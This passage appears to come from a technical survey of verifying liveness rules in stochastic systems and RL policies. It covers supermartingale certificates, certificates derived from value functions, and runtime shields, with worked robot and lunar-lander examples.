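V must never be negative, because otherwise a decrease on average does not guarantee that a program ends. Takisaka, Qing and Zhang (2026), in *Weakly Non-Negative Supermartingales for Omega-Regular Verification*, give a known counterexample, a program that loops while x is at least 0. In each round x stays at 0 except for a small and shrinking chance that it drops to a very negative number. On average x falls by 1 per round, yet the probability that the loop ends is at most 0.5. Takisaka and colleagues prove that a weaker requirement is still sound for a broad class of programs. Using it raised the share of 170 synthetic test programs they could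 verify by 20 to 23.5 percentage points.

### Finding a certificate

Abate, Giacobbe and Roy's 2024 paper extended certificates from Büchi conditions to all omega-regular rules that hold with probability 1. To find a certificate automatically, the designer needs a formula for the system's dynamics, including its random disturbances, that lets the average next value of V be calculated symbolically. The designer also chooses a template for V, such as a linear function with unknown coefficients. A solver then searches for coefficients that meet the requirements in every state of the invariant. It can search for the invariant and the controller's settings at the same time.

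Each of the paper's 11 test problems took less than 30 seconds, but the systems were small, such as a one-room thermostat. In one thermostat problem, supplying an invariant and a controller that already kept the temperature safe cut the time from 28.6 to 4.6 seconds. A large neural network would be much harder to fit into such a template.

If the solver finds nothing, the rule may still hold. Kura and Unno (2025), in *A Hierarchy of Supermartingales for ω-Regular Verification*, describe a program that counts down from n to 0, adds 1 to n and starts again. It returns to the start of its outer loop infinitely often, but each round takes longer than the last, so no fixed M is large enough. The robot that keeps doubling the time between charges has the same problem. Kura and Unno's generalised certificate drops the limit M and covers the counting program.

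A fair random walk on the integers is even harder, because it returns to 0 with probability 1 but its expected return time is infinite. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate and Ichtchenko, 2026) presents certificates that exist whenever the rule holds with probability 1, provided the states can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, which is impossible for continuous positions.

For a constraint such as "satisfy the rule with probability at least 0.9", Henzinger and colleagues use two functions. One gives an upper bound on the probability of ever leaving a chosen region, and the other is used to prove that a run that stays there keeps making accepting visits. In their example, the rule is that a number x must return to 0 or below infinitely often. The number starts between 2 and 3 and changes at each step by a random amount between −2 and 1, but if it passes 100, it is stuck there.

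Their safety function is −9 + 5x/16, which is negative while x is below 28.8. It starts at η = −8 or lower, falls by ε = 5/32 on average and has one-step changes within a range of width M = 1. By a known inequality, the probability of leaving the region is at most

exp(8ηε/M²) = e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.00005.

The rule therefore holds with probability at least 0.9999. The search took 27 seconds. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*, by Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2025), gives upper as well as lower bounds on the satisfaction probability.

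### Certificates from value functions

Reinforcement learners already estimate a function on states, namely the expected future reward. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, prove that it can provide a certificate. Give a reward of 1 at each accepting visit, with ordinary discounting, and let U(s) be the policy's value from state s. If the expected wait for the next accepting visit is at most some H from every state of the invariant, then

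W(s) = 1/(1 − γ) − U(s)

is a certificate.

If the robot chooses between the charger and the corridor with equal probability and γ = 0.9, W is about 6.58 at the charger, 7.31 in the aisle and 7.58 at the dock. On average, W falls by about 0.30 from the aisle and 0.27 from the dock. Maximising this reward can select the wrong policy, as the two-action example showed, but the value function for the same reward can still prove that a given policy is correct.

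Abate and colleagues tested the idea on a grid of 400 cells with eight rules. For each rule, they used one policy that satisfied it with probability 1 and one that did not. The certificate conditions held for every policy that satisfied its rule and for none of the others. For the rule "visit zone b infinitely often", a model checker gave the two policies satisfaction probabilities of 1 and 0.22.

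They calculated these values exactly, from known transition probabilities. A neural network only approximates them, and the margin for error can be tiny. The proof guarantees that W falls by an average of (1 − γ)γᴴ⁻¹ per step. For γ = 0.99 and H = 1,000, that is about 0.0000004, while W can be as large as 100. Abate and colleagues leave continuous spaces to future work and write that no data-driven method yet exists for finding certificates for omega-regular rules in general.

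### Shields for liveness

A shield is a program that adjusts a trained policy's actions while the robot runs. It can enforce G ¬stairs by blocking the shortcut, but for G F charger there is no single action to block.

Anand and colleagues turn the rule into a strategy template, which sorts actions into three kinds:

- Unsafe actions, which the robot must never take.
- Co-live actions, which it may take only finitely often.
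- Live groups of actions. If the robot keeps returning to states where a group's actions are available, it must keep taking at least one of them.

Under G F charger ∧ G ¬stairs, the agent must visit the charger infinitely often and never enter the stairs. The shortcut is therefore unsafe, and the agent must never take it. The action "return to the charger" from the aisle is a live group by itself, which means that if the agent is in the aisle infinitely often, it must take this action infinitely often. Under F G charger, the agent must eventually stay at the charger forever, so leaving the charger would be co-live, meaning the agent may do it only finitely many times.

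The shield keeps a counter for each co-live action and each live group. When the policy proposes action probabilities, the shield sets those of unsafe actions to 0. It lowers the probability of a co-live action by γ times the number of times the robot has taken it. It raises the probability of a live action by γ times the number of visits to the group's states since the robot last used the group. Here γ is an enforcement parameter, not a discount factor. The shield then sets negative values to 0, rescales the rest to add up to 1, removes any action whose probability is at or below a threshold θ, and rescales again.

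Suppose the policy in the aisle always proposes the corridor with probability 0.86, the shortcut with 0.10 and the charger with 0.04. With γ = 0.2 and θ = 0.1, a robot that takes the corridor at its first two steps in the aisle gets these probabilities:

| Step in the aisle | Counter | Corridor / shortcut / charger after the adjustment | After rescaling | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
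| 1 | 0 | 0.86 / 0 / 0.04 | 0.956 / 0 / 0.044 | 1 / 0 / 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.86 / 0 / 0.24 | 0.782 / 0 / 0.218 | 0.782 / 0 / 0.218 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.86 / 0 / 0.44 | 0.662 / 0 / 0.338 | 0.662 / 0 / 0.338 |

At the first step, the threshold removes the charger because its probability is too low. If the robot skips the charger 39 times in a row, the corridor's share drops below 0.1, the shield forces the robot to charge, and the counter returns to 0. The gap between visits can never exceed 80 steps, so these settings impose a deadline that the rule doesn't contain.

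Co-live actions instead become less likely each time the policy takes them, until their probability reaches 0. If the policy leaves the charger with probability 0.3 and γ is 0.1, the probability of leaving falls to 0.22 after one departure, 0.125 after two and 0 after three.

Anand and colleagues prove that the shielded policy satisfies the rule on every run, or with probability 1, depending on how they compute the template, as long as the robot starts in a state from which this is possible. They also prove that if it is possible from every state, the shield reduces discounted reward only slightly when γ and θ are chosen suitably. For the same result with average reward, the robot must also be able to keep moving between all the states while satisfying the rule.

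To compute the template, the designer needs the full graph of possible transitions, but not their probabilities, the rewards or the policy's inner workings. During the run, the shield needs the current state and the policy's proposed action probabilities. A missing transition in the graph could invalidate the guarantee.

### How the shield performed

In 383 grid worlds, a robot trained only for average reward also had to keep visiting a target region. Anand and colleagues counted its visits over 100,000 steps. Raising γ increased the visits but reduced the reward, which fell more steeply when the target was far from the rewarding cells. Adding randomness to the policy instead gave far fewer visits for a similar reward. The researchers could not compare their method with the closest earlier liveness shield because that shield's code was not public.

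On a simulated cooking game with up to 2.2 million states, computing the shield took about an hour. The designer computes it once, before deployment, and can change γ during the run without retraining the policy.

In the last test, a simulated lunar lander had been trained to land safely, but not on any particular spot. The shield had to steer it to a randomly placed helipad. The lander's true state has eight continuous dimensions, so Anand and colleagues approximated it crudely with a 60 × 60 grid of positions and assumed that each action moves the lander by one cell. The formal guarantee doesn't carry over to the real dynamics.

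Over 200 simulated runs, the unshielded policy landed on the helipad 10.5% of the time. A shield that only blocked unsafe moves raised this to 31%, and the liveness shield with a well-chosen γ raised it to 87%. Sampling error alone is about five percentage points either way. The task ends at the first landing, so it tests "eventually" but not "infinitely often".
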